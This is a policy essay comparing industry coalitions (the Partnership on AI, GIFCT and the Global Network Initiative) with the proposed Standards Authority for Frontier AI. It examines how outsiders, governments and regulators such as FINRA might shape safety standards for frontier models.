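*PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) contains 22 guidelines. The Partnership on AI published the first version on 24 October 2023, about a week before Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety. A developer picks one of three model types, from narrow to frontier, and one of four ways of releasing the model, from closed development to open access. The website produces a list of minimum practices and further recommendations. More capable and more widely available models get longer lists, and all 22 guidelines apply to a frontier model released with restricted access.

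Many of the guidelines concern testing. For example, developers should disclose their planned tests before development begins, report safety incidents and let outside researchers evaluate the model. Others cover human rights, environmental damage and severe effects on jobs. The web version of *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* tells developers to pay data workers, who label training material or check a model's answers, above the local living wage, or to hire contractors that do.

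This is a broader idea of safety than the one in the Forum's papers, which concentrate on severe risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. The mix of participants is a plausible reason. The guideline on human rights due diligence resembles something Access Now had wanted three years earlier. Still, guidelines are hard to trace to particular groups. VentureBeat noted in 2020 that the Partnership rarely revealed which members had contributed to its position papers, and its staff could have added the social guidelines without prompting.

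Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president at Meta and vice-chair of the Partnership's board, called the framework one of the most comprehensive of its kind. Esha Bhandari of the ACLU called it a critical contribution to public discussion, but said that documented harms from automated systems made updated regulation urgent. The ACLU was therefore willing to help write voluntary rules without treating them as a substitute for law.

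The public could comment for twelve weeks, until 15 January 2024. According to the Partnership on AI's *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines*, commenters argued that responsibility for safety extends beyond the original developer as models become easier to obtain and adapt. This matters most for open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because the developer cannot withdraw the systems that other people build with them.

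The Partnership had promised an update for spring 2024, but the expanded version, the Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024), came in November. It added guidance for companies that adapt models, services that host them and developers who build applications on them. So the comments visibly affected who the guidance covers. The Forum has not promised as much for its jailbreak framework. But the introduction credits "extensive stakeholder feedback" without naming anyone, so readers cannot tell whether the idea for the expansion came from charities worried about gaps or from model developers who wanted others to share the work.

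The Partnership also drew on this guidance in *PAI Response to NTIA RFC Open Foundation Models* (2024), its submission to a US Commerce Department agency that was studying open models. The Partnership argued that officials should impose special measures on open models only where those models create additional risk.

None of this shows whether a company changed how it releases models. Executives' praise at the launch doesn't show that their companies complied, and the guidance describes itself as a framework rather than a full set of instructions. The 2023 version promised a group that would apply it through yearly case examples and publish the findings. These could show which guidelines a company had followed and which it had found impractical, but someone outside the company would still have to verify them.

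The Partnership has done something similar for synthetic media, meaning images, sound and video that AI creates or alters. By 2025, 18 supporters of its synthetic media framework had submitted case studies. Google and the civil society groups Meedan and Code for Africa wrote the final round. In the Partnership's *Annual Report 24* (2025), an OpenAI manager said the framework had been "beneficial" for working out responses to shared problems. Case studies give outsiders more to examine than a list of supporters does, but each organisation chooses what to disclose. The case studies also cannot show what a company would have done without the framework.

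### Work in 2025 and 2026

The Partnership has recently paid more attention to people who have no seat in bodies like it. Its 2025 report acknowledges that "people impacted by AI are left out of critical conversations". That year it published guidance urging organisations that build or use AI to work closely with those people. It also published guidelines on involving the public when companies collect demographic data to look for discrimination. Another report argued that companies' disclosures about AI mostly ignore workers, and that workers should help decide what companies disclose.

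These recommendations also apply to the Partnership. Its partners are organisations, so a warehouse worker or a benefits claimant can reach it only if a partner takes up their case. The 2025 partner list includes groups concerned with work, such as United for Respect, but no trade union.

The Partnership on AI's *Announcements* page records the October 2025 launch of the SAIGE Council, an expert advisory body meant to support its "excellence and independence". A European steering committee followed in December.

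Some of the Partnership's recent work relates to rules for advanced models. It published a 2025 report on how developers document their foundation models, and says that NIST, the US standards agency, cited it. The Partnership also took part in discussions on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In early 2026 its announcements covered business use of AI, privacy and the economy. In March it published a piece on assurance, the independent checking of claims about AI systems, which is relevant to the year's debate over frontier standards.

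The Partnership's breadth makes it an awkward place to settle such standards. Its partners include banks, broadcasters and a furniture retailer, many of which use models without building them. A wide membership helps in deciding what counts as harm, but most partners could add little to a discussion of how to test a frontier model for dangerous biological knowledge. Anthropic is also not a partner, although its staff helped with the 2023 guidance and could do so again.

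### Technical working groups at MLCommons

Outsiders can also take part through technical work. MLCommons, an engineering consortium best known for measuring the speed of AI hardware and software, builds its AILuminate benchmark in open working groups. The benchmark tests chatbots by giving them prompts about hazardous subjects and grading their answers. The Partnership on AI's *Safe Foundation Model Deployment* page lists a joint workshop with MLCommons on AI safety in November 2024, and the Partnership welcomed MLCommons as a partner in April 2026.

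A working group lets a small organisation influence details that a board leaves to others. A director of the Partnership has no comparable say over any single guideline. A suicide-prevention charity in a working group, for example, could propose prompts that resemble how people in distress write, and argue that a chatbot should fail if it gives a helpline number but then describes a method. If the group agrees, that judgement becomes part of the test and can lower the score of a company that has never consulted the charity.

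The charity's main expense is staff time. An employee who attends a one-hour meeting each week and spends three hours preparing would work about 200 hours a year on this, which at $50 an hour is $10,000 before any fees or travel. A large AI company can send several engineers to every meeting, so even a group open to everyone may produce a benchmark that mainly reflects the companies' views. A seat on the Partnership's board takes less time, about 50 hours a year according to the tax return, and doesn't require someone who can evaluate a chatbot's answers.

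The charity also gains little control over what happens to the benchmark afterwards. Unless it has a vote in the consortium, it cannot stop the members from moving money to another project or dropping the category it worked on. A board seat could give it a say in those decisions.

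## Two older technology coalitions: one on terrorist content, one on privacy and free expression

Internet companies made similar promises to outsiders years before AI companies did. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017 to help platforms find terrorist material. Only companies vote on its board, which is advised by a committee of governments and civil society groups. The Global Network Initiative (GNI), founded in 2008, deals with government orders to censor users or hand over their data. Its board includes companies, rights groups, academics and investors, but no governments.

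### How the terrorist-content database works

At first, an executive committee of senior people from the four founding companies ran GIFCT. GIFCT's *About Our Leadership*, a page from that period, promised to "foster collaboration" with smaller companies, civil society, academics, governments and bodies such as the UN. In March 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and livestreamed the attack on Facebook. Users re-uploaded the video faster than platforms could remove it. In response, the companies made GIFCT a separate non-profit with its own director and an Independent Advisory Committee.

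GIFCT's main tool is a shared database of hashes, which are digital fingerprints of images, videos and other files. It works like this:

1. A member company finds, say, a propaganda video on its service and judges that it meets GIFCT's criteria.
2. Software turns the video into a hash, a string of digits calculated from its content.
3. The company adds the hash to the database with labels describing the material, but does not share the video itself.
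4. Other members calculate hashes for files on their own services and compare them with those in the database.
5. When two hashes match, each company decides under its own rules whether to delete the file, send it to a human reviewer or leave it up.

An ordinary cryptographic hash is little use against altered copies, because changing one pixel changes the whole hash. Platforms therefore also use perceptual hashes, which stay nearly the same when someone shrinks or compresses a file. PDQ, an open-source method from Facebook, gives every image a string of 256 ones and zeros. Two unrelated images will differ in about 128 places, as two random strings would. Facebook suggests treating two images as a match if they differ in 31 places or fewer. A higher limit would catch more altered copies but also wrongly match more innocent pictures.

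The database holds about 2.4 million hashes, according to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026). Outsiders wanted to oversee it because one company's mistake can spread to the others. Suppose a witness films a bombing as evidence of a war crime, and a platform labels the footage as propaganda. Every other member that checks the database will then get a match on the same footage. Each can leave it up, but a platform with two moderators may delete every match without reviewing it. A rights group could not find the error by reading the database, because a hash does not show what was in the footage. It would need the original file, which the platform may no longer have.

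### What rights groups objected to in 2020

When GIFCT invited applications for its advisory committee, human rights and civil liberties organisations responded by sending its four founding companies a letter of concerns, published by APC, an international network of digital-rights groups. They wrote again on 28 July 2020 to GIFCT's new director, Nick Rasmussen, a former head of the US National Counterterrorism Center. In this second letter, published by the American digital-rights group CDT (2020), they worried that government members of the committee could bring about "extra-legal censorship", that companies were using the hash database more and for a wider range of content, and that GIFCT remained secretive.

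Extra-legal censorship means that a state gets speech removed without using its legal powers. A government that wants a lawful video taken down normally has to pass a law or persuade a court. Its official on GIFCT's advisory committee could instead suggest that GIFCT widen its criteria to cover such videos. If the companies agree, many platforms may delete the video for breaking their rules. Its maker would have no court order to appeal against and might never find out that a government was involved.

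The committee cannot add a hash or change the criteria, which partly answers this objection. But an official's advice carries more weight than a charity's because the official's government can regulate or fine the companies. GIFCT also limits government seats to members of the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of states that have pledged to support human rights online. This keeps out the most repressive governments, though democratic ones sometimes want lawful speech removed too.

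The committee's confidentiality rule makes government pressure harder to detect. Members may use what they hear in a meeting but may not reveal who said it. This probably makes officials and activists speak more frankly. But if an official pressed for the removal of lawful content, a rights advocate in the room could not publicly name the official or the government.

GIFCT argues that governments should be included because no single sector can deal with the problem. *Bridging Sectors* (Fink and Lebsack, 2026), co-written by GIFCT's executive director, Naureen Chowdhury Fink, describes the involvement of civil society, governments and technology companies as a founding principle of its work. Officials can know things that platforms do not, especially in the hours after an attack. According to GIFCT's *News & Updates*, it activated its response to material from an attacker six times between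 14 September and 21 October 2026, for events in Croatia, the Philippines, Italy, South Africa, Romania and Malaysia. An official could confirm what had happened or warn that a video was circulating. But an official could do that as an on-call contact, without a seat on the committee that advises on GIFCT's priorities.

### The human rights assessment and the committee's powers

In July 2021, GIFCT published a human rights assessment it had commissioned from BSR, a consultancy that advises companies on social responsibility. Bias was one of BSR's main concerns. The database relied heavily on a UN sanctions list made up largely of Islamist groups, so platforms risked missing far-right material while wrongly deleting posts by Muslims. BSR's recommendations included a human rights policy, more openness, and broader criteria that took account of what material does as well as who made it.

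GIFCT adopted much of this. In the same month it announced that it would extend the database to attackers' manifestos, publications carrying a terrorist group's branding, and links to terrorist material. It issued a human rights policy in December 2022. By 2025 it was giving member companies human rights guidance and had widened its contacts with UN human rights officials, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025*. Extending the database helped with the bias but added to growth that rights groups had already complained was excessive in 2020. None of the changes gave outsiders a vote on the board.

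The advisory committee did gain the right to a response from the board. GIFCT's interim rules (2021) gave the board three duties towards the committee: to provide a secretariat, to pay non-governmental members' costs on request, and to make time for civil society members to talk to the board. By March 2025, the board could ignore advice only if it explained why, according to the committee's chair in GIFCT's *Independent Advisory Committee Annual Report 2024 and Forward Plan for 2025* (2025). The terms of reference that GIFCT (2026) adopted in January 2026 require a formal response to every set of recommendations. The Frontier Model Forum has made no such commitment to the people who comment on its jailbreak framework.

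Under these terms the committee meets at least quarterly, in time to comment on board business two weeks before each board meeting. It writes an annual report on GIFCT's priorities and performance, and can advise on who should qualify for membership. Its chair, who may not come from a government or a member company, sits on the board without a vote. The board and the committee exchange summaries of their minutes. An adviser with these rights can at least raise an objection before a decision, unlike someone who can only write a public letter.

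The companies still have considerable influence over their advisers. GIFCT pays the chair as a contractor and employs the committee's secretariat, and its board endorses new committee members. To protect their independence, committee members normally may not seek GIFCT funding or take part in its working groups. But they can lose their seats for damaging GIFCT's reputation if two thirds of the committee agree. The companies cannot expel a critic by themselves, but this rule gives rights advocates on the committee a reason to hesitate before criticising GIFCT in the press.

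The effect of the advice is harder to judge. The committee's report on 2024 covers 31 recommendations and describes progress on many of them, but GIFCT's staff might have done some of this anyway. An earlier report, GIFCT's *Independent Advisory Committee Annual Report* (2023), called for more contact with member companies, which suggests the committee did not work closely with the people who decide whether to delete a file.

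Working groups involve outsiders more closely in the practical work. Charley G. (2026) reports in *GIFCT’s 2025 Working Groups Deliver Multistakeholder Outputs Progressing Safety Efforts Online* that the latest groups included companies, civil society and governments from 40 countries and helped develop guidance for GIFCT's tools. As at MLCommons, outsiders with time to attend may influence a document without having any say over who later uses it.

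### GIFCT in 2025 and 2026

GIFCT is gaining member companies, and its advisory committee is changing form. GIFCT had 39 members in November 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Member Forum* (2025), and 44 a year later, according to GIFCT (2026). Members elected Discord and Twitch to join Meta, Microsoft and YouTube on the board for 2026, and GIFCT was opening another elected seat for companies.

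X, formerly Twitter, held a seat on GIFCT's board for years as a founder, and a governance note still listed it as a member (GIFCT, 2022). Businessworld's *Tech industry group concerned over extremist content on X* later described fears that X's presence was undermining GIFCT's work. Researchers at the Community Security Trust, a British charity that combats antisemitism, had reportedly found propaganda from banned groups within ten minutes of searching X. The advisory committee could raise such a problem but could not vote to remove a director. By August 2026, X was no longer on the board.

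In the same month, GIFCT's *Governance* page listed the committee's members as ten from civil society, six governments and two intergovernmental bodies (the European Union and the UN Security Council's counter-terrorism directorate). Nine of the civil society members had joined as individuals, and the tenth represented RSIS, a graduate school in Singapore. The six governments therefore held seats as governments, but no rights group or charity held one in its own name. An individual member may be expert and independent, but if that person stops speaking for the people an organisation represents, the organisation cannot replace them.

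By 13 November 2026 GIFCT's *Governance* page named only three civil society members, alongside the same six governments and two intergovernmental bodies. The terms of reference require at least 60% of the committee to come from outside government. Both versions of the page leave the chair's and vice-chair's names blank. If both were additional civil society members, the non-governmental share fell from 12 of 20 (60%) to 5 of 13 (38%). In August civil society could have won a majority vote on the committee, but by November the governments and intergovernmental bodies could outvote it.

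Nothing suggests a mass resignation. Members serve terms of up to three years, and GIFCT was replacing the committee. It announced a change to how it works with outsiders on 2 October and a new Independent Advisory Council on 18 November. It described the new model as more flexible, integrated and driven by expertise. But the rights groups complained in 2020 about power and secrecy, not a lack of experts, so whether the council keeps the 60% rule and the right to a formal answer matters more to them than expertise.

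States can also work with GIFCT without a seat on the committee. In January 2026 the United States decided to leave the Freedom Online Coalition, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US To Leave Global Forum on Cyber Expertise*. Leaving would make it ineligible for the committee under the existing rules. The government with the most legal power over GIFCT's founders would then have no formal place in GIFCT but would keep that power. The British government was not on the committee's list in August either, yet that month GIFCT announced a report on file sharing that it had produced with the Home Office. The counter-terrorism directorate sits on the committee and also signed a memorandum of understanding with GIFCT in June 2025, according to GIFCT's review of the year, *2025* (2025).

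### The Global Network Initiative's board and company assessments

GNI left governments out because it exists to help companies resist them. The best-known case behind its founding is that of Shi Tao, a Chinese journalist sentenced to ten years in prison in 2005 after Yahoo gave the authorities information about his email account. The US Congress questioned Yahoo and other companies about their conduct in China. In 2008 Google, Microsoft and Yahoo launched GNI with human rights groups, academics and investors, and agreed to principles on free expression and privacy. Under these principles, a company should, for example, interpret government demands as narrowly as it can and challenge those that appear unlawful.

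Companies hold about half the seats on GNI's board, much as they do at the Partnership on AI, and the other three groups share the rest. Investors are an unusual addition. They can press a company's management about human rights as its owners, which a charity can do only if it buys shares. In 2025 GNI's board met at the headquarters of the Norwegian telecoms company Telenor, and GNI's *Rebalancing Power* warned that governments were asserting more control over digital spaces.

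The Partnership publishes guidance and leaves companies to decide whether to follow it. GNI has its members assessed every few years. Each company chooses and pays an assessor, usually a law or auditing firm, from those GNI's board has approved as independent and skilled. The assessor reads the company's internal policies, interviews staff and studies a sample of cases in which governments demanded data or the removal of content. The assessor can use these cases to check whether the company follows its own policies, such as a requirement that a lawyer review every demand.

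The company may withhold some material, including legally privileged advice, trade secrets and anything the law forbids it to disclose. The assessor then reports to GNI, and the full board decides whether the company is making a good-faith effort to apply the principles and improving over time. GNI publishes the board's conclusions and a general account of the assessors' findings. The detailed reports stay confidential, and many of the published examples do not name the company.

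This gives civil society real power, because its directors question the company and vote on the result. But good faith is a lenient standard. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo all met it in the first full round, which GNI reported in January 2014, and so did all eleven companies in the round it reported in 2020. Perhaps they all deserved to, since companies that volunteer for an assessment are likely to be better than average. But the results would look the same if the board were reluctant to fail a member that could leave. Assessors also have a commercial reason to be lenient, because the company will choose an assessor again in a few years.

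### The Electronic Frontier Foundation's departure in 2013

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, left GNI in October 2013, saying it could no longer sign joint statements when secrecy rules prevented corporate members from telling it how the US government had interfered with their security. It acknowledged that many in the industry disliked the interference too. Newspapers had begun in June to publish documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), about the agency's access to data held by large internet companies, several of which belonged to GNI.

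Yahoo's experience shows how little a vote could have helped. In 2007 it refused to comply with a surveillance order and challenged it in a secret court. It lost in 2008, after the government had asked for fines of $250,000 a day. Yahoo had done roughly what GNI's principles call for, yet for years it could not tell the rights groups on the board that the case existed. A director's vote to demand a document does not make it legal for the company to hand it over.

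The same problem affected the assessments. GNI acknowledged in its January 2014 report that US law had kept assessors from examining secret national security demands. They could check how a company handled ordinary police requests, but not the surveillance that had caused the scandal. A favourable result therefore covered less than a user might reasonably have assumed.

EFF left GNI because it could not know whether the companies were telling it everything, whereas Access Now left the Partnership on AI seven years later because it thought the companies were not listening. The other rights groups that stayed in GNI had a case for doing so, since they could still examine and influence how companies dealt with demands that were not secret. Some of the secrecy eased in January 2014, when the US government let companies publish rough numbers of national security demands after Google, Microsoft,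 Yahoo and others had gone to court. GNI had also called for more transparency, but the lawsuits and the public anger over Snowden's documents put much more pressure on the government than a vote of GNI's board could.

### How far the two cases apply to AI

GIFCT's database most resembles the Frontier Model Forum's exchange of jailbreaks. In both, one company reports something harmful so that others can block it. But a terrorist video remains recognisable after compression, while an attacker can rewrite a jailbreak in different words. Developers therefore have to understand why a jailbreak works and test their own models, so sharing is less likely to lead many companies to automatically block the same harmless content. Much frontier safety work has no equivalent to a matching file. When a company tests whether a model could help make a biological weapon, people may disagree about which test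 to use and how much risk is acceptable.

The danger of giving governments a seat also depends on the subject. Rights groups feared that officials would make GIFCT remove too much speech. In testing for biological weapons, the more obvious danger is that companies will do too little, and an official may know from classified work which steps stop most would-be attackers, information a company can't easily get elsewhere. But if the same official proposes that chatbots refuse questions about organising a protest, the 2020 objection applies in full. An AI coalition could reasonably let officials help design biological weapons tests but keep them out of decisions about lawful speech, or at least publish what they ask for.

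GNI's reason for excluding governments applies less well to AI. Its members needed a place to discuss how to resist state demands, and having officials present would have defeated the purpose. AI developers may need such a place too, as states take more interest in their models. But the public also needs someone who can inspect those models and order changes, which a board of companies and charities can't do.

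GNI's assessments are easier to copy. An AI coalition could have approved assessors check whether a developer ran the safety tests it had promised, review a sample of releases, and report to a board on which outsiders vote. The coalition could improve on GNI by choosing the assessors itself and paying them from a common fund. Anonymous examples would be less useful, because there are so few frontier developers that readers could often guess which one was meant.

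Legal secrecy is a smaller obstacle for most AI safety work than it was for GNI. A developer usually withholds test results to protect trade secrets or to avoid helping attackers, and it can still show them to a director who signs a confidentiality agreement. It can't do this if a government classifies the results or orders it to keep them secret. A rights group on an AI coalition's board would then have a vote on a matter that the companies could not legally explain to it, as EFF did in 2013.

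## The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and government's place in it

None of the coalitions described so far answers to a government. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed one that would. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic took up the idea, but by late September they were reportedly planning to set up the body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, without government oversight.

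### What Hassabis proposed in July

Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, called on the United States to set up a standards body that would test frontier models before release. He took as his example the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates US brokers under federal supervision. Most of the money would come from industry, because the body would need expensive specialists and a great deal of computing power. It would work like this:

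1. The body picks a set of benchmarks and a threshold. Any model above the threshold counts as "frontier-class", and models below it, such as those from most start-ups and universities, are exempt.
2. The developer voluntarily submits the model up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests the model's abilities in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk fields, and looks for signs of deception. Federal agencies and the US National Labs help with tests that bear on national security.
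4. After release, the developer works with the body to fix critical flaws.
5. Once the tests have proved "effective and robust", the US makes passing them a condition of release in its market.

Read literally, "up to" 30 days is a maximum, so a company that handed over its model two days before release would comply. The developers would help write the first tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, so nobody could train a model to pass them. If the danger grew, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the developers.

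The essay's only detail about who would govern the body is that its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. Hassabis promised a majority-independent board, with some seats for government and industry, in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The independent members he had in mind were winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and people with similar credentials. Such a board could have a majority from outside the companies and still include nobody from a rights group, a union or a consumer organisation.

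Hassabis wants the rest of society involved in other questions, such as how the economy should work once machines do most of the labour, but he treats testing as a technical matter. Much of it is technical, though somebody also has to choose the pass mark. Experts can measure whether a model gives a would-be poisoner slightly more help than a textbook does, but whether the public should accept that extra help is a political question.

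Axios reported that Hassabis had spent months briefing the Trump administration, other AI companies' leaders and European officials before he published the plan. Its report mentioned no civil society groups. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan within a day, according to the South African news site TechCentral, though xAI's Elon Musk called it only a good starting point for discussions.

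The companies had their own reason to want officials involved. A month earlier, export controls had forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest models overnight, which Hassabis called "a bit of a wake-up call". Testing against a published protocol would have been more predictable. But TechCentral pointed out that the new body would not remove Washington's export-control powers, so a determined administration could still act outside the process.

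### How government dropped out of the plan

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an idea that came from Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that the three were going ahead on their own and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027.

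The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but chose to go ahead without the government when that didn't happen. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays The Information's explanation that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. This is plausible, given that Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior AI adviser until the end of June, had said that "there will not be an FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines, and President Trump had dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes". The government's absence therefore seems to be at least partly its own choice.

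The reported tasks also differ from those in the July proposal. Stan lists standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) adds that the body would set practical benchmarks for safety promises the three companies have already made in public, and that the companies had not decided whether the body should test models itself.

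That decision matters because a body that runs its own tests examines the model directly, while one that only certifies auditors may leave each developer to choose and pay its own auditor, which is the weakness of the Global Network Initiative's assessments.

The July proposal gave the US government supervision, the top step on the six-step scale, along with a board seat and joint work on some tests. The September plan removes supervision, and the reports do not mention the board seat or the joint testing. Officials might still advise the body or receive its results.

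By 4 December 2026 there was no public sign that the three companies had launched the body, appointed a chief executive, adopted a charter or named a board. The plan may still be on schedule, since early 2027 was always one of the target dates. ETV Bharat reported in September that the companies had approached Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar, a former director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, about the top job. Either would know how Washington works, but a former official doesn't represent the government and can't make commitments on its behalf.

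Civil society has no reported role in the body, whether as voter, adviser or formal consultee, though the charter could still provide one. Hassabis, who first proposed the body, stopped running Google's AI work in August and is now chair of Google DeepMind, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). The December article also reported that he planned to spend more time on policy.

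### How FINRA regulates brokers

FINRA is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026). It writes and enforces rules for brokers, watches the markets for manipulation and insider trading, and licenses people who sell securities. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees it.

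Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join FINRA. If a firm secretly overcharges its customers, FINRA's staff can demand its records, and a disciplinary panel can fine, suspend or expel it. Because membership is compulsory, expulsion normally ends the firm's business with the public. The firm can appeal inside FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court.

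FINRA must also file new rules with the SEC, which publishes them for comment and can reject them. Some routine changes take effect at once, but the SEC can suspend them. The SEC can also amend FINRA's rules on its own initiative. On FINRA's board, "public governors", who may not have significant business ties to the industry, must outnumber the industry's governors. The board appoints the public governors.

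| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal (July) | The companies' plan (as reported in September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for almost all brokers who serve the public | Voluntary testing at first, compulsory later for release in the US | No power reported over companies that stay out |
| Board | More public than industry governors | Independent majority, plus industry, government and open-source seats | Open |
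| Approval of rules | The SEC can reject or amend them | Federal oversight, but no approval procedure | None by government |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Exclusion from the US market in the second stage; no mention of fines | Open |
| Appeal | To the SEC, then the courts | Open | Not to a supervising agency; an internal appeal is open |

These features depend on one another. Expulsion is a serious threat to a broker because it can't trade without belonging to FINRA. An AI developer that left a voluntary body could keep selling its models immediately afterwards. It might lose customers, especially if banks, hospitals or government departments decided to buy only from members, but then the customers would be enforcing the rules.

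Foreign developers would be even harder to hold to the rules. Hassabis wants the rules to cover every frontier model, wherever it was developed, but, as TechCentral noted, he does not explain how a US body would make Chinese companies such as DeepSeek submit their models. Barring an open model from the US market would keep law-abiding American businesses from using it but do little to stop anyone else.

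Even FINRA has trouble using its strongest penalty, expulsion, without government review. In November 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred it from expelling a firm called Alpine Securities before the SEC could review the case. The court thought a private body with so much power over a company's survival probably needed a public agency to supervise it. If Congress made the AI body's tests compulsory, it would probably have to restore some of the supervision the September plan leaves out.

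An outside appeal would matter most to smaller developers. A small developer whose model failed a test might suspect that its rivals had written the test to keep it out. At FINRA, a firm with that kind of complaint could take it to officials who do not work for its rivals.

FINRA's board structure is the feature the AI body could copy most easily, since the founding companies can give outsiders a majority without any new law. They would still have to define "independent". FINRA's definition depends on a person's lack of business ties, so a retired executive could meet it as easily as a consumer advocate. If the founding companies choose the independent directors and can replace them, the majority may be less independent than it appears.

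### Who should be able to stop a release

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in June for a federal agency with the legal power to block unsafe models. Axios and TechCentral report that he compared it to the Federal Aviation Administration, which must approve a new type of airliner before it can carry passengers. Anthropic's part in the private body is consistent with this, because a company can ask for a law and still prepare for Congress not passing one.

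An agency has a great advantage in that it can bind companies that would never volunteer. It also takes the writing of the rules away from companies. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the US advocacy group ARI, accepts that developers' expertise should inform the rules but argues that those who might gain from weak oversight must not write them. ARI's blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), would have a federal regulator set the standards with input from industry practice, government analysis and independent research. The government could also step in when a threat developed faster than the standards, subject to prompt court review.

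The best reply is that the agency may be incompetent or abuse its power. ETV Bharat reports complaints from industry insiders that CAISI, the government's testing centre, lacks the expertise and money to examine the newest models. The R Street Institute, a think tank, warned after Anthropic's suspension that export controls had become "a standing policy tool" against any company that became inconvenient. A general power to block models might be even easier to use against such companies.

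Supporters of an agency have reasonable answers to both points. Congress could fund the agency through fees on developers, as it already does for much of the FDA's work on new drugs. A statute can spell out the grounds for blocking a model and let the company challenge the decision in court. Anthropic had no such procedure in June, so on this point a well-written law would protect developers better than the present arrangement.

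By December Congress had several drafts to choose from. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies and require models to meet standards set by the government.
- The MONITOR Act would require a licence for each release of an advanced model, and would rely on independent organisations to check it.
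- The FRONTIER Act would also rely on independent organisations, but it contains no binding federal safety standards.

A private body that certifies auditors could have a role under either of the last two, but it would have less to do under the first.

None of this is law yet, and the delay is the strongest argument for Hassabis's staged approach. Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after passage, which would have been June 2028 even if Congress had passed it the day Hashim and colleagues described it. A voluntary body could start sooner and drop a bad test after three months, before it became law.

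Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, doubts that the voluntary stage would achieve much. TechCentral quotes him telling reporters that without compulsion "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard". He gave two examples of international bodies that worked, both of which carried real penalties for anyone who ignored them: the Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering, and the Basel committee on banking.

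His examples also give the other side some support. The Financial Action Task Force cannot fine anybody, but it publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks and governments then treat those countries with suspicion. A private AI body could have some influence in the same way if insurers and large customers acted on its findings, but it would have to publish the unfavorable ones, including those about its founders.

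Hassabis's answer to Wheeler is the compulsory second stage. He does not say who would decide when the tests were ready for it, and the companies could not impose it on the market themselves. In July they at least expected a government partner. Under the September plan, they could complete the first stage and, if it suited them, never move to the second.

According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards, and Meta wants each company, rather than any private or public authority, to make sure that its own products are safe. This position has some merit. If every developer relies on the same test, they will all miss any danger that the test misses, while companies using different methods may catch one another's mistakes. Companies can also take precautions without a shared authority's permission.

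But a developer bears only part of the harm when its model helps somebody attack a hospital, so it has less reason to be careful than the hospital would like. Zuckerberg's position would be more convincing if courts made developers pay for the rest. The SAFE AI Act would partly do this by holding them liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. In practice, Meta does take part in joint safety work. It belongs to the Frontier Model Forum and signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors.

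Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, accused the big American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He said he wanted guardrails too, and that the dispute was over who writes them and whose interests they protect. The open-source and independent directors in the July proposal would partly address his objection, but it is unclear from the September reports whether the plan still includes them.

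Other critics, including Bill Gates, say that self-regulation is not enough for AI. Defenders of the Standards Authority can agree and still want it, as long as companies don't use it as an argument against legislation. Wheeler fears that governments will use it that way, because a process limited to the companies gives governments "cover to appear to be doing something".

Most governments had little say even in the July version. The board that Hassabis described could include US officials, but TechCentral noted that the plan gave neither South Africa nor any other African country a say in which models reached its market. On 22 September, two days before The Information's report, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI. Hassabis hopes that an American body will lead to shared international standards, but until then other countries would have to accept tests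 they did not design.

### Why the companies may need the government's blessing

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements almost automatically, such as a pact between rivals to fix prices or sell less. They judge most others by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. AI companies that exchange technical details of a cyberattack should face little legal risk, but a joint pause looks much more like a pact to sell less.

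AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold also influences whether and when a competitor's model can clear it. The cost of testing can have a similar effect. To take invented figures, a $5 million round of tests would cost 0.025 per cent of revenue for a developer with revenue of $20 billion, and 10 per cent for a challenger with revenue of $50 million.

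SEC oversight makes FINRA's legal position easier. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange, which had made its members cut their private telephone wires to a Texas broker without telling him why. No agency could review that decision. In 1975 the Court protected the same exchange from a suit over fixed commissions because the SEC could review those. An AI body that drops government oversight may therefore also give up a legal defence.

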